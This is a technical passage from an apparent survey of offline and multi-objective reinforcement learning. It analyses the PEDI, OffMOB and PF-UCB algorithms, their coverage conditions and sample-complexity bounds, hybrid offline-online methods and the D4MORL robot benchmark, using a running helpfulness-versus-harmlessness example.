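$$U = 2(1+\rho)\sqrt{m}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h) + \max_i \Gamma^{c_i}_h(s_h,a_h)\Bigr],$$

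where *m* is the number of costs and *H* is the number of steps. The expectation follows the path of the optimal policy π^\*, so only margins along that path matter. This is the several-objective version of the argument at the start of this section.

How fast *U* shrinks depends on coverage. Wu and colleagues consider environments whose costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Suppose the optimal policy visits each combination of situation and action at most ς times as often as the log does, a condition called single-policy coverage. Then *U* is at most of order ς/√*N*, up to logarithmic factors and constants of the problem, where *N* is the number of logged runs. Quadrupling the number of runs therefore roughly halves the bound.

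Wu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on suboptimality. For any algorithm, there is some linear environment and some log for which the expected suboptimality is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal path. PEDI's suboptimality bound is therefore the best possible in the worst case, apart from the optimisation error and factors for the horizon, the dimension and the geometry of the constraints. They don't prove a lower bound for constraint violation, so another algorithm might have a stronger safety guarantee.

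### A bound that can be too large to help

Wu and colleagues describe PEDI as the first provably efficient algorithm for this problem "without any assumption on the coverage of the dataset". They do assume that the log comes from the environment in which the policy will act. The bounds then hold for any log because the margins grow wherever data are scarce, but this can make the bounds uninformative.

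Suppose there is one step and two costs, and the log never contains the best action. The natural estimate for an untried action is a cost of 0 with a margin of 1. Even with ρ at its smallest value of 2, *U* is then 6√2, or about 8.5. Both costs are between 0 and 1, so the constraint violation can't be more than √2, or about 1.4. PEDI's bound on the violation is more than 5.6, so even a policy that breaks the safety limits as badly as possible would satisfy it.

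The formula can also be loose when coverage is good. With margins of 0.05 on both A and B, the theorem's bound on the violation is at least 0.28 (again ignoring the optimisation error), although the policy in the example was 0.05 under its limit. The developer can't calculate *U* from the log either, because *U* depends on the path of an unknown optimal policy.

Another part of the proof is more useful for checking safety. When the margins are valid, PEDI never estimates a cost below its true value, so if the final policy's estimated costs meet the limits, its true costs do too. A developer can make this check without knowing the optimal policy, but a safe policy can fail it. With margins of 0.4, B's estimated harm is 0.5 although its true harm is 0.1, so even a policy that always refuses would fail a limit of 0.45. PEDI still returns a policy in this case, and a developer who didn't look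 at the estimates wouldn't know that the log was too small to certify any policy.

### How OffMOB handles every weighting

A developer who changes *g* must rerun PEDI, and the guarantee then depends on how well the data cover a different optimal policy. OffMOB avoids the rerun. In the setting that Cheng and colleagues study, the system observes a situation, picks one of *K* actions and receives a score on each of *m* objectives, with higher scores again being better.

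OffMOB trains a separate neural network to predict each objective. It then subtracts a margin of error from each prediction:

$$\underline f_i(x_a) = f_i(x_a) - \beta\,\lVert \phi_i(x_a)\rVert_{\Lambda_i^{-1}}.$$

Here *x*_a describes action *a* in the current situation, and *f*_i is the network's prediction for objective *i*. The vector φ_i describes how this prediction would respond to small changes in the network's parameters, and Λ_i summarises the corresponding vectors for the logged actions. The margin is therefore small for an action that resembles many logged ones and large for an unfamiliar one. The number β sets the overall level of caution.

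When a user supplies a weighting *w*, OffMOB applies the Tchebycheff rule to these lower estimates. It picks the action with the smallest value of

$$\max_i \; w_i\,\bigl(z_i - \underline f_i(x_a)\bigr),$$

where *z* is the ideal point. The weighting plays no part in training the networks. The published algorithm does sample random weightings as it goes through the log, but they have no effect on the network updates. The result is a set of predictors and a decision rule that can use any weighting later.

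Another way to cover many trade-offs is to choose a small set of policies in advance. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* does this by combining pessimistic estimates of policy values with a search for the set that dominates the largest region of possible outcomes. OffMOB is more convenient for a developer who doesn't know which weightings users will want.

Cheng and colleagues measure OffMOB's error as the gap between its largest weighted shortfall and the smallest achievable one, averaged over situations and uniformly random weightings. This average can be small even when OffMOB does badly for some users. If the error is 0.2 for a tenth of the weightings and zero for the rest, the average is only 0.02.

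OffMOB always picks a single action, so for its guarantee to make sense, its error also has to be measured against the best single action for each weighting rather than the best randomised mixture of actions. At equal weights, the better of A and B has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.3 from an ideal point of (0.9, 0.9). A mixture with 46% A reduces this to about 0.16. If the comparison included such mixtures, OffMOB's error wouldn't go to zero even with unlimited data.

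### Coverage for one weighting or for all of them

OffMOB's coverage condition requires a finite number κ such that, for every weighting and in every logged situation,

$$\frac{\pi^*_w(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)} \le \kappa \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here π^\*_w is the optimal policy for weighting *w*, and μ is the behaviour policy. This condition lies between single-policy and global coverage. The rarest optimal action determines κ for every weighting.

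Suppose 60% of the logged responses are full answers, 39% are refusals and 1% are half-answers, and each of the three is optimal for some weighting:

| Weightings to cover | Rarest optimal response | Share of the log | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Full answer | 60% | 1.7 |
| Harmlessness only | Refusal | 39% | 2.6 |
| All weightings | Half-answer | 1% | 100 |

With the same log, a developer with a fixed weighting might have excellent coverage, while someone who wants the whole front has a coverage coefficient of 100. Running PEDI separately for many trade-offs wouldn't avoid this, because the half-answer would be the optimal policy for some of them.

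Cheng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of OffMOB is at most of order

$$m\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\tilde d\,\log(nK/\lambda)}{n}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of log entries and λ is a setting that keeps the networks close to their starting parameters. The effective dimension *d̃* measures how complicated the data look to the networks, and can be much smaller than the number of parameters.

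The main term is proportional to κ/√*n*. If half-answers made up 10% of the log, κ would be 10. At 1% it is 100, so the main term is ten times larger, and offsetting that requires a hundred times as many entries. Ignoring the logarithm, a guarantee that would need 10,000 entries at 10% needs a million at 1%.

Poor coverage may require less extra data than this. If half-answers make up 1% of the log instead of 10%, a developer who only wants to estimate their average score needs just ten times as much data, because 1% of 100,000 entries gives the same 1,000 trials as 10% of 10,000. The √(*C*/*N*) bound for one objective and one situation scales the same way, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case when *C* is at least 2.

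The hundredfold increase therefore comes from Cheng and colleagues' bound, and they don't prove that it is necessary. Having several objectives doesn't cause it, since *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyses a very similar algorithm for a single objective, and that bound is also proportional to κ/√*n*. Having several objectives mostly changes κ itself, because the log has to cover more policies.

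### Tests on synthetic data

Cheng and colleagues tested OffMOB on artificial problems with 3 objectives, 30 actions and up to 2,000 log entries. They used three kinds of curved score function and repeated each experiment five times. OffMOB had a lower average error than all five alternatives on each kind of problem. For one kind, they also varied the amount of noise in the scores, and OffMOB still had the lowest error.

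OffMOB clearly outperformed one alternative, a greedy version with the same trainable networks but no margin of error. This is evidence that pessimism helps. But the researchers tuned OffMOB's caution level β by a grid search over values from 0.01 to 10, and the greedy version has no such setting. At 0.01 OffMOB is nearly greedy, so a search that used the true scores should find a setting that does at least about as well as the greedy version. A developer with only a log doesn't have the true scores and would have to choose β some other way.

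Pessimism made almost no difference for another pair of methods, which used fixed features from an untrained network. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that when the model can't represent the true scores, its margins of error are unreliable too. Such a model can produce a small margin where its prediction is wrong.

The logs in these tests were also unusually favourable. The behaviour policy picked at random among the Pareto-optimal actions 90% of the time and explored the other 10%. If 10 of the 30 actions are Pareto-optimal and exploration is uniform, each of the 10 makes up about 9.3% of the log, and κ is about 11. To build a log like this, a developer would already have to know which actions are Pareto-optimal.

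The experiments show that OffMOB can learn which good action suits which weighting when the log already concentrates on good actions. They don't show how quickly performance falls as κ rises, because none of them varied the exploration rate or removed compromises from the log.

The theorem assumes very wide networks, with a width that grows with the number of log entries. The tests instead used hidden layers with 50 units and kept only the diagonal of the matrix Λ. These shortcuts are common, but the proof doesn't cover them.

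### Where the ideal point comes from

Cheng and colleagues define the ideal point *z* from the true best scores in the current situation. The published algorithm uses *z* to choose actions, but doesn't list it as an input and has no step for estimating it. In a synthetic test, an experimenter can calculate *z* from the known score functions, but a real log doesn't contain it.

An error in the ideal point can change the choice between two responses whose scores are known exactly. Suppose a developer puts a weight of 0.52 on helpfulness and 0.48 on harmlessness and chooses between A, with scores of (0.9, 0.2), and B, with scores of (0.3, 0.9). If the best attainable helpfulness is 0.9, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.336 for A and 0.312 for B, so the rule, which minimizes this shortfall, selects B. But if an untried response would score 1.0 on helpfulness, B's shortfall rises to 0.364 while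 A's stays at 0.336, and the rule selects A.

OffMOB's coverage condition makes the ideal point *z* easier to estimate. The best action for a single objective is also optimal for a weighting that counts only that objective, so if the condition holds, the log contains the actions that determine *z*. The developer still has to estimate those actions' scores and correct for the optimizer's curse. A fixed reference point, such as a perfect score of 1 on every objective, would avoid this estimation, but it would change which compromise each weighting selects. The developer would also have to explain the weightings to users in terms of that point.

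### When coverage of the best policy is not enough

PEDI needs valid margins of error for every cost and every transition, which are available for small tables and linear models but hard to get for large neural networks. The alternative is to choose a set of candidate functions for predicting long-run scores, called a function class, and use the log to narrow it down. This is difficult when there are several steps and several constraints.

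To update its direction, the algorithm needs the constraint values of its current policy, as Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. During training, that policy may take actions that the log doesn't cover, even if the optimal policy takes only covered ones. Bad estimates of the constraint values then push the direction the wrong way. PEDI copes with this because its estimates err only towards higher costs.

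Ko and colleagues instead reweight the logged data and avoid evaluating each intermediate policy separately. If the log covers an optimal policy, their method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the optimal score and of meeting the constraints. However, the function class has to contain the value functions of every policy, not just those of the optimal one. They show that if the class is only required to contain the optimal policy's value functions, the optimisation can have a solution that doesn't correspond to an optimal policy.

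Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove a more general negative result about Q\*, the function that gives the best total score obtainable after each action in each situation. Researchers usually require two properties of the class of candidate functions. Realizability means that the class contains the true Q\*. Bellman completeness means that updating any candidate by one step of lookahead gives a function that is also in an available class. The paper constructs problems where the number of samples needed can be arbitrarily large, even though both properties hold, the class has only four candidates and the data cover the optimal policy well.

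The construction has a single objective and three decisions. The learner first chooses between two actions, one with an average reward of 1/2 and the other with a slightly higher average of 1/2 + Δ. Either action leads to one of a huge number of intermediate situations, each with only one available action. The better first action always leads through these to a good final situation, and the worse one leads to a bad one. The log contains only one of the three final actions, which gives a reward of 1 in the good situation and 0 in the bad one. In the bad situation, one of the unlogged actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2, but the log contains no evidence about which is which.

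The best obtainable reward is 1 in both final situations, so Q\* has the same value at every intermediate situation. Knowing these values therefore doesn't help a learner tell which intermediate situations lead to the good final situation. But in the bad final situation, getting the reward of 1 requires risking an action that isn't in the logs, so a learner that sticks to the safe action needs to choose the right first action.

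The log contains two kinds of evidence about which first action is right. One is the difference in immediate rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples to detect. The other is which final situation each first action leads to. The log stores each step separately, so the learner has to find the same intermediate situation in two entries, as the end of one step and the start of the next. This takes about √*S* samples when there are *S* situations.

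With Δ = 0.01 and a hundred million situations, both clues take on the order of 10,000 samples. Until then the learner can do little better than guess the first action, and it loses about 0.5 on average by guessing. In simpler offline problems, a learner that fails to distinguish two actions that differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01.

Enough data would identify the right choice here, unlike in the case of the untried response. But no fixed amount is enough for every problem of this form, because Δ can be made smaller and *S* larger. Storing complete runs would solve this example, since each run would connect its first action to its ending. Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore extend the construction to longer tasks, where the number of complete runs needed grows at least as fast as the smallest of 2^*H*, √*S* and 1/Δ², up to factors that depend on the required accuracy and polynomially on the horizon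 *H*.

This result doesn't contradict the guarantees for PEDI or OffMOB. PEDI's bound grows with the size and dimension of the environment, so it is also large for these problems. OffMOB handles only one decision at a time, so the construction doesn't apply. The result does matter for tasks with many steps, which Cheng and colleagues name as the next extension. A single objective is a special case of several, so learning a policy for every weighting is at least as hard as learning one for a single objective.

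How a learner applies pessimism also matters. Suppose the log is compatible with two worlds. In one, action *x* scores 1 and action *y* scores 0. In the other, *x* scores 0.49 and *y* scores 0.51. A learner can pick the action with the best worst case, which is *x*, and lose at most 0.02. Some algorithms based on Q\* instead find the world whose best score is lowest and act optimally in it. They pick *y* and lose 1 if the first world is the real one. Liu, Snyder and Wei's algorithm uses the first kind of pessimism with a set of candidate Q\* functions.

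Their positive results need further assumptions. It helps if the best action beats every other by a clear margin in every situation. Penalising policies for moving away from a reference policy also helps, because small errors in the estimated values then can't cause an abrupt change of action. With such a penalty, they prove that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough when the log covers the optimal policy, though the guarantee is for the penalised score.

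In the three-decision example, a learner that could interact with the environment would need only one run to identify the right choice. It could try either first action, follow it to the end, and see which final situation it reached.

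## Exploring before the weighting is known

One run was enough to settle the three-decision example because the question was known in advance. A developer who wants a good policy for every weighting has to learn much more about the environment and decide what to try. PEDI and OffMOB don't help with that decision because they learn from a fixed log.

In *Accommodating Picky Customers*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) study a learner that collects its own data before it knows the weighting. Their example is a self-driving car whose developers can't know in advance whether a passenger will prefer a steady ride or fast acceleration. They call the problem preference-free exploration, where "preference" means a weighting.

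In the exploration phase, the learner makes *K* runs of *H* steps each, always from the same starting state, without seeing any weighting. In the planning phase, it receives a weighting and must produce a policy without collecting new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policies produced for all possible weightings must each score within ε of the best achievable under their own weighting.

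The learner is given each action's score on every objective in each situation, but not which situations the actions lead to. The untried response C fits this setting if we treat the user's reaction as the next situation. The developer knows how bad it is for a user to mix two products, but not how often C leads users to do so.

### How the learner explores

Wu, Braverman and Yang's algorithm is PF-UCB, short for preference-free upper confidence bound exploration. Before each run, it does the following:

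1. Count how often it has taken each action *a* in each situation *s*. Call this count *N*(*s*,*a*). Estimate the probabilities of the next situations from the observed frequencies.
2. Give each combination of situation and action a bonus that shrinks as its count grows. Up to constants and logarithms, the bonus is

$$c(s,a) \approx \frac{H^2 S}{N(s,a)} + H\sqrt{\frac{\min(d,S)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where *S* is the number of situations and *d* is the number of objectives (*m* in earlier formulas).

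3. Plan backwards from the last step to find the policy with the largest total bonus. The objectives all have weight zero, so their scores play no part.
4. Follow that policy for one run and add the results to the data.

Because the learner plans backward, it will choose earlier actions that lead to a rare situation. In the two-turn conversation, the log had no guarded reply after a full answer. The bonus for that reply also raises the value of giving a full answer in the first turn, so the learner gives one to test the guarded reply in the second.

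*Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts a standard example, the combination lock, to two objectives and shows that the number of runs simple exploration needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a lock has four options at each step, a random sequence opens it about once in a million runs when there are ten steps, and about once in a trillion when there are twenty.

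When a weighting arrives, PF-UCB calculates one policy for each of its *K* exploration runs. For each run, it takes the data collected before that run, adds a smaller bonus to the weighted scores, and calculates the best policy. It then returns one of the *K* policies at random.

This planning is optimistic, which is normally a mistake with a fixed dataset, but it works here because the exploration bonus was larger than the planning bonus. If planning could still greatly overestimate an action's value, the explorer would have had an even stronger incentive to try that action. Wu, Braverman and Yang prove that, for any weighting, the error of the policy calculated from the data before a given run is at most about 2.7 times the total bonus the explorer expected from that run. These expected bonuses sum to order √*K* over *K* runs, so the average error falls in proportion to 1/√*K*.

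### How many runs it takes

For small enough ε, the number of runs (or trajectories) that PF-UCB needs is at most of order

$$\frac{\min(d,S)\,H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, where *A* is the number of actions. Each step's weighted score is between 0 and 1, so a run's total is between 0 and *H*, and ε is an error in that total.

The factor min(*d*,*S*) arises because the exploration must work for every weighting. The proof lays a fine grid over the weightings and applies Hoeffding's inequality at every grid point. The grid has about (3*H*/ε)^*d* points, and the number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to *d*. The same argument works with a grid over the possible values of the *S* situations, so the factor is the smaller of *d* and *S*.

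Suppose there are 3 objectives, 20 situations, 4 actions and 10 steps, and the developer accepts an error of 0.5 out of a possible 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 3 × 10³ × 20 × 4 / 0.5², or 960,000 runs. Halving the accepted error would quadruple the bound.

This figure is useful for comparisons, but not for planning how many runs to collect. The full bound has another term, *H*²*S*²*A*/ε, which adds 320,000 runs here before its squared logarithm is included. At 95% confidence, the logarithms raise the main term to about 10 million runs and the other to about 34 million, before constants. An error of 0.5 is therefore too large for the main term to dominate.

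Wu, Braverman and Yang also give a lower bound of order min(*d*,*S*)*H*²*SA*/ε² for any algorithm. It has one fewer factor of *H* and comes to 96,000 runs in the example. But Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, points out that a lemma in its proof doesn't hold as stated. The lemma concerns an environment where every action leads to one of *d* outcomes, each with a probability within ε/*d* of 1/*d*, and each objective rewards a different outcome. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted scores of any two actions differ by at most 2ε/*d*. The lemma requires the learner to come within ε/12 of the best score, so with 24 or more objectives every action is good enough and the learner needs no data.

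Wu, Braverman and Yang took the lemma from work on arbitrary scores, where every outcome can score as much as 1. Weights that add up to 1 can't produce such scores, but the upper bound doesn't depend on the lemma.

### Preparing for arbitrary scores

A developer might instead want data that support any scores, including objectives nobody has thought of yet. Researchers call this reward-free exploration. PF-UCB's bound for it is of order *H*³*S*²*A*/ε², which is 6.4 million runs in the example. Knowing that only three objectives matter therefore reduces the bound by a factor of almost seven.

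However, Wu, Braverman and Yang note that the best method for arbitrary scores saves a factor of *H*. Its bound in the example is about 640,000 runs, compared with PF-UCB's 960,000, and its data would also work for every weighting of the three objectives. PF-UCB has the better main term only if the number of objectives times the number of steps is less than the number of situations. In the example, that product is 30 and there are 20 situations.

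### When an adversary picks the weighting

In a second version of the problem, the learner receives the weighting at the start of each run and has to perform well immediately. An adversary may choose the weightings to make the learner perform as badly as possible. The algorithm for this version, MO-UCBVI (multi-objective upper confidence bound value iteration), adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to the weighted scores and follows the policy that looks best.

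Its regret is the total shortfall over *K* runs, where each run's shortfall is measured against the best policy for that run's weighting. For large *K*, a refined version of MO-UCBVI that takes account of variance has regret at most of order

$$\sqrt{\min(d,S)\,H^2 S A K},$$

up to logarithms, whatever weightings the adversary picks. A hundred times as many runs therefore increase the bound only tenfold, and the average shortfall per run falls to a tenth. Wu, Braverman and Yang also state a matching lower bound, but it relies on the same faulty lemma.

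Most work on a single objective compares the learner with one fixed policy, which is a much easier standard. Wu, Braverman and Yang simulated an environment with 15 objectives, 20 situations, 5 actions and 10 steps, and drew weightings at random for 5,000 runs. Even the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, had regret that grew in proportion to the number of runs, as did Q-learning, a standard single-objective method. MO-UCBVI's regret grew more slowly. The worst possible weightings were too hard to compute, so the simulation doesn't show how well MO-UCBVI performs when an adversary chooses the weightings.

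### The planning phase is offline

Once exploration ends, PF-UCB must work from a fixed dataset, like any offline learner. It is still guaranteed to find a good policy for every weighting because its exploration was designed to fill gaps in that dataset.

The learner in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) first estimates how often each policy would reach each combination of situation and action. It then calculates a mixture of policies whose data would cover these combinations well enough to keep the error of later offline learning low, whatever the scores turn out to be. It uses this mixture as the behaviour policy to collect the main dataset, then gives the dataset and the scores to a pessimistic offline algorithm.

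Li and colleagues also warn that exploration aimed at one set of scores can work poorly for another. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 conversations to find the most helpful of A, B and the good response C, with the scores from the worked example. The learner drops a response once its average helpfulness plus the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality falls below A's 0.9. If the observed averages are close to the true ones, it drops B after 7 trials and C after 55, and sends A in the other 938 conversations.

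This is efficient if only helpfulness matters. But B's harmlessness is known only to within about 0.56 after 7 trials, so a developer who later cares mostly about harmlessness has learned almost nothing about the response that is best by that standard. Dividing the same 1,000 conversations evenly would have given each response about 333 trials and a margin of about 0.08 on both objectives.

### Sharper rates since 2021

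Several later results reduce the number of runs needed when the developer cares about a limited list of scoring rules, which can be single objectives or particular weightings. The method of Li and colleagues needs on the order of *H*³*SA*/ε² runs if ε is small enough. That is 320,000 in the example, but a further term, *S*⁴*A*⁴*H*⁶/ε, adds about 82 trillion. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) relaxes the restriction on ε and reduces the further term to 32 million. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removes the restriction.

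These three results allow the transition probabilities to change from step to step. PF-UCB needs *H* times as many runs in that setting, which would raise its total from 960,000 to 9.6 million.

Chen and Zhang's learner has access to the *M* scoring rules while it explores. Before each run, it picks a rule at random and follows the policy that looks best under that rule. It then repeats each run eight times, because fresh data avoid the optimizer's curse. For every rule, the learner compares an optimistic estimate of the policies' scores with a conservative one from the fresh data. It is more likely to pick rules with a large gap in later runs, so exploration shifts towards the rules for which its estimates are most uncertain.

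The number of runs is at most of order

$$\frac{S A H^3 \log M}{\varepsilon^2},$$

multiplied by the fourth power of another logarithm. That factor is about 12,000 in the example at 95% confidence, so the improvement may matter only for much larger problems or much smaller errors.

The guarantee covers only the scoring rules on the list. If the only two rules are helpfulness and harmlessness, the learner could return A and B without identifying C as the best response at equal weights. The developer could instead list a fine grid of weightings, but the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to *d*, so the factor of *d* reappears.

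Chen and Zhang also prove a lower bound of order *SAH*³ min(log *M*, *S*)/ε² for certain ranges of the parameters. A learner that is ready for every weighting is also ready for each objective separately, so this bound applies to preference-free exploration too, with *M* equal to *d*. When *d* is smaller than *S*, the minimum number of samples therefore grows with the number of objectives at a rate between log *d* and *d*.

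Wang shows that the logarithm is enough if the learner has a simulator that it can start in any situation. The number of simulated steps needed to serve every weighting is of order

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\bigl(S,\ \log(e\,d)\bigr),$$

up to logarithms of the other quantities, and Wang proves a nearly matching lower bound. Here *H* is an effective horizon, which measures how far ahead rewards still matter. Going from 3 objectives to 1,000 would multiply the cost by less than four if there are at least eight situations.

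The learner tries every action in every situation equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans for a rounded version of the requested weighting. Because of the rounding, extra objectives require little extra exploration. If we draw objectives at random according to their weights, the plain average of the draws approximates the full weighted sum. With 80 combinations of situation and action, 289 draws are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of the weighted sum for every combination, even if there are thousands of objectives. The learner therefore has far fewer distinct weightings to prepare for than a full grid would contain.

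Wang's result isn't directly comparable with the others because it is measured in single steps of a simulator, which can start from any state. A learner in a real environment has to reach a state before it can try actions there.

### Where free exploration is not possible

PF-UCB's main term is 48,000 runs for each of the 20 situations in the example. A learner that treats every possible conversation with a language model as a separate situation could never visit them all. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration* (Hu and Yu, 2026) extends the theory to environments that are linear in known features. Its learner keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines them only when someone requests a weighting.

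Methods that use neural networks have less theoretical support. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) trains one network by interaction to serve all weightings. Across eight benchmark tasks, it had the best average rank among recent methods on one standard measure of how well a set of policies covers the front. The proofs cover only finite tables of situations and actions, and the paper gives no theoretical analysis of the network version.

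Wu, Braverman and Yang's theorems extend to many nonlinear rules for combining objectives, provided the rule applies to the scores at each step. The Tchebycheff rule applies to a policy's total scores, so it needs a different method. Qiu and colleagues provide one that explores first and then plans for any number of weightings.

Requiring the objectives to be known is a stronger condition than it may seem. PF-UCB's exploration uses the number of objectives but not their scores, so a developer who allows for a fourth objective from the start can decide later what it measures. Someone still has to score every action in every situation on that objective. For a chat assistant, working out what counts as harmless is a large part of the problem.

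PF-UCB also requires that every action be allowed. Its bonus is largest for actions that nobody has tried, and it ignores harm because every objective has weight zero during exploration. In a hospital, it would give patients certain doses because they were untested. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a company that can't put a potentially unsafe driving controller on the road to collect better data. A simulator avoids the danger, but the resulting policies are only as good as the simulator.

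### Starting from a log and adding a few trials

Many developers have a log and can also run a limited number of new trials. Suppose the log contains thousands of uses of A and B but none of C, and the developer includes them in the learner's visit counts. A and B then have almost no bonus, so the learner tries C first. By the earlier calculation, 220 trials of C give an error of at most 0.1 on both objectives with 95% confidence. Without the log, it would take 660 trials to learn as much about all three responses.

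This works only if the log still describes the current environment. If users have changed since the developer collected it, the large counts for A and B are misleading, and nothing prompts the learner to check either response again. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) therefore treats changes in the environment as a key factor alongside coverage. For small state spaces, *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) also addresses how to combine old and new data after the transition probabilities have shifted.

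How cautious a policy should be also depends on such changes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic policies, which seek high predicted scores, with cautious ones, which avoid actions with uncertain outcomes, all trained on the same log. The most cautious policy did best when the online task matched the log, but the most optimistic did best when the experimenters changed the environment's dynamics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings with different tasks and logs of different quality.

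The proposed method, HiP3, therefore waits until it is online to choose how cautious to be. During offline training, it learns a model of the environment from the log and uses that model to train a pool of policies that range from optimistic to cautious. Once online, it picks a policy from a shortlist at each step based on the current situation and fine-tunes that policy with the new data. On simulated control tasks, HiP3 had the best average performance both when the task stayed the same and when it changed.

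HiP3's two objectives are a high predicted score and low uncertainty, so its experiments don't test whether it can serve users with different aims. A developer could train a similar pool of policies for different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness and let users choose among them. But if the log contained no half-answers, the pool might contain no good compromise, and the developer would still have to use some of the new trials to look for one.

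## Simulated robots with some trade-offs missing from the data

Experimenters can't tell from a log of conversations how good a partial answer that isn't in the log would have been. With simulated robots, they can train a policy from a log alone, then run it and measure what it achieves. Zhu and colleagues started this line of tests in 2023 with D4MORL, a benchmark made from their 1.8 million logged runs.

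The benchmark has six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A walker, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah" each trade speed against saving energy. An ant trades movement in one direction against movement in another, and a hopper trades running against jumping. The sixth task adds energy saving to the hopper's two objectives. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the log has a separate score for each objective at every step.

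### Making the logs

The behaviour policies came from online learning with PGMORL, an evolutionary algorithm that trained a collection of policies in the simulator to approximate the Pareto front. It produced about 70 policies for the ant and 2,445 for the three-objective hopper. For each run, Zhu and colleagues drew a weighting at random, picked the policy that best matched it and recorded what the robot did.

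In the expert logs, the robot always follows the chosen policy. In the amateur logs, it multiplies the policy's action by a random number between 0.35 and 1.65 on 65% of steps. The swimmer's amateur logs are noisier because the other 35% of its actions are completely random.

The benchmark has three spreads of weightings. The broadest is uniform over all the weightings that Zhu and colleagues considered reachable. For the other two, they in effect drew a random number for each objective and divided each by the total. In the medium spread, the numbers range from zero to a maximum, so with two objectives about half of the weightings give the first objective between 1/3 and 2/3 of the weight. In the narrow spread, the numbers range from 1/3 to 2/3 of the maximum, so practically all the weightings give it a share between those limits.

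Zhu and colleagues excluded the weighting with 100% on running and 0% on jumping because the hopper can't run without leaving the ground. The benchmark matches weightings to policies by the share of a policy's total score that comes from each objective, and no hopper gets its whole score from running. A developer could still care only about running, and some policy would be best for that developer. The experimenters knew which shares were reachable because they had policies trained in the simulator, but someone with only a log can't tell whether a missing compromise is impossible or was never tried.

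### Hypervolume and sparsity

Two measures summarise how good a set of policies is. One is hypervolume, the size of the region of value vectors that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a reference point. With two objectives, it is an area.

The full answer A scores (0.9, 0.2), and the refusal B scores (0.3, 0.9). With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers a rectangle of area 0.18 and B covers one of area 0.27. The rectangles overlap by 0.06, so the hypervolume is 0.39. Adding the good version of C, which scores (0.7, 0.7), raises it to 0.59.

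Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies on the front, and lower is better. For a set *P*,

$$\text{sparsity}(P) = \frac{1}{|P|-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k}\bigl(\text{gap between neighbours } k \text{ and } k+1 \text{ on objective } i\bigr)^2.$$

A and B differ by 0.6 in helpfulness and 0.7 in harmlessness, so their sparsity is 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85. With C between them, the squared gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by two gives a sparsity of 0.245. Nearly identical policies would also have very low sparsity, so researchers usually treat hypervolume as the main measure.

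Hypervolume can change little even when individual users lose a lot. If we remove A from the set of three, the hypervolume falls by only 7%, from 0.59 to 0.55, but a user who cares only about helpfulness now gets a helpfulness score of 0.7 instead of 0.9. Dominated policies also have no effect on hypervolume, even if the system would give one to a user who asked for a particular weighting.

### Predicting actions from a weighting and a target

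Zhu and colleagues' method, PEDA (Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents), learns by imitation. A network learns to predict the logged action from the robot's current state, a weighting of the objectives and the score still to come on each objective. The most successful version, MORvS(P), uses only the current state, while another, MODT(P), uses a transformer and the last 20 steps.

To run the trained policy, a developer must supply a weighting and a target score for each objective. Setting every target to the highest logged score for that objective fails because no run achieved that combination, so the network was not trained on it. PEDA therefore fits a linear regression that predicts suitable targets from the weighting. Zhu and colleagues fitted this regression on the expert logs even for networks trained on amateur logs, so the amateur results depend on some expert data about which scores are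 achievable.

The table gives MORvS(P)'s hypervolume as a percentage of the behaviour policies', for logs with the broadest spread of weightings:

| Robot | Expert log, compared with expert policies | Amateur log, compared with amateur policies | Amateur log, compared with expert policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 101% | 108% | 96% |
| Half-cheetah | 100% | 102% | 100% |
| Hopper | 97% | 89% | 84% |
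| Hopper, three objectives | 92% | 90% | 74% |
| Swimmer | 100% | 132% | 86% |
| Walker | 99% | 100% | 96% |

PEDA nearly reproduces the front that generated the expert logs. When trained on amateur logs, it beats the behaviour policies on three robots but never beats the experts. Part of this gain may come from removing noise. Minimising squared error pushes the network's prediction towards the average amateur action, which is roughly the expert's action on every robot except the swimmer, because the random multipliers average 1. But noise removal can't explain the whole gain, because a simpler network that copied actions without target scores beat the amateur policies only on the swimmer.

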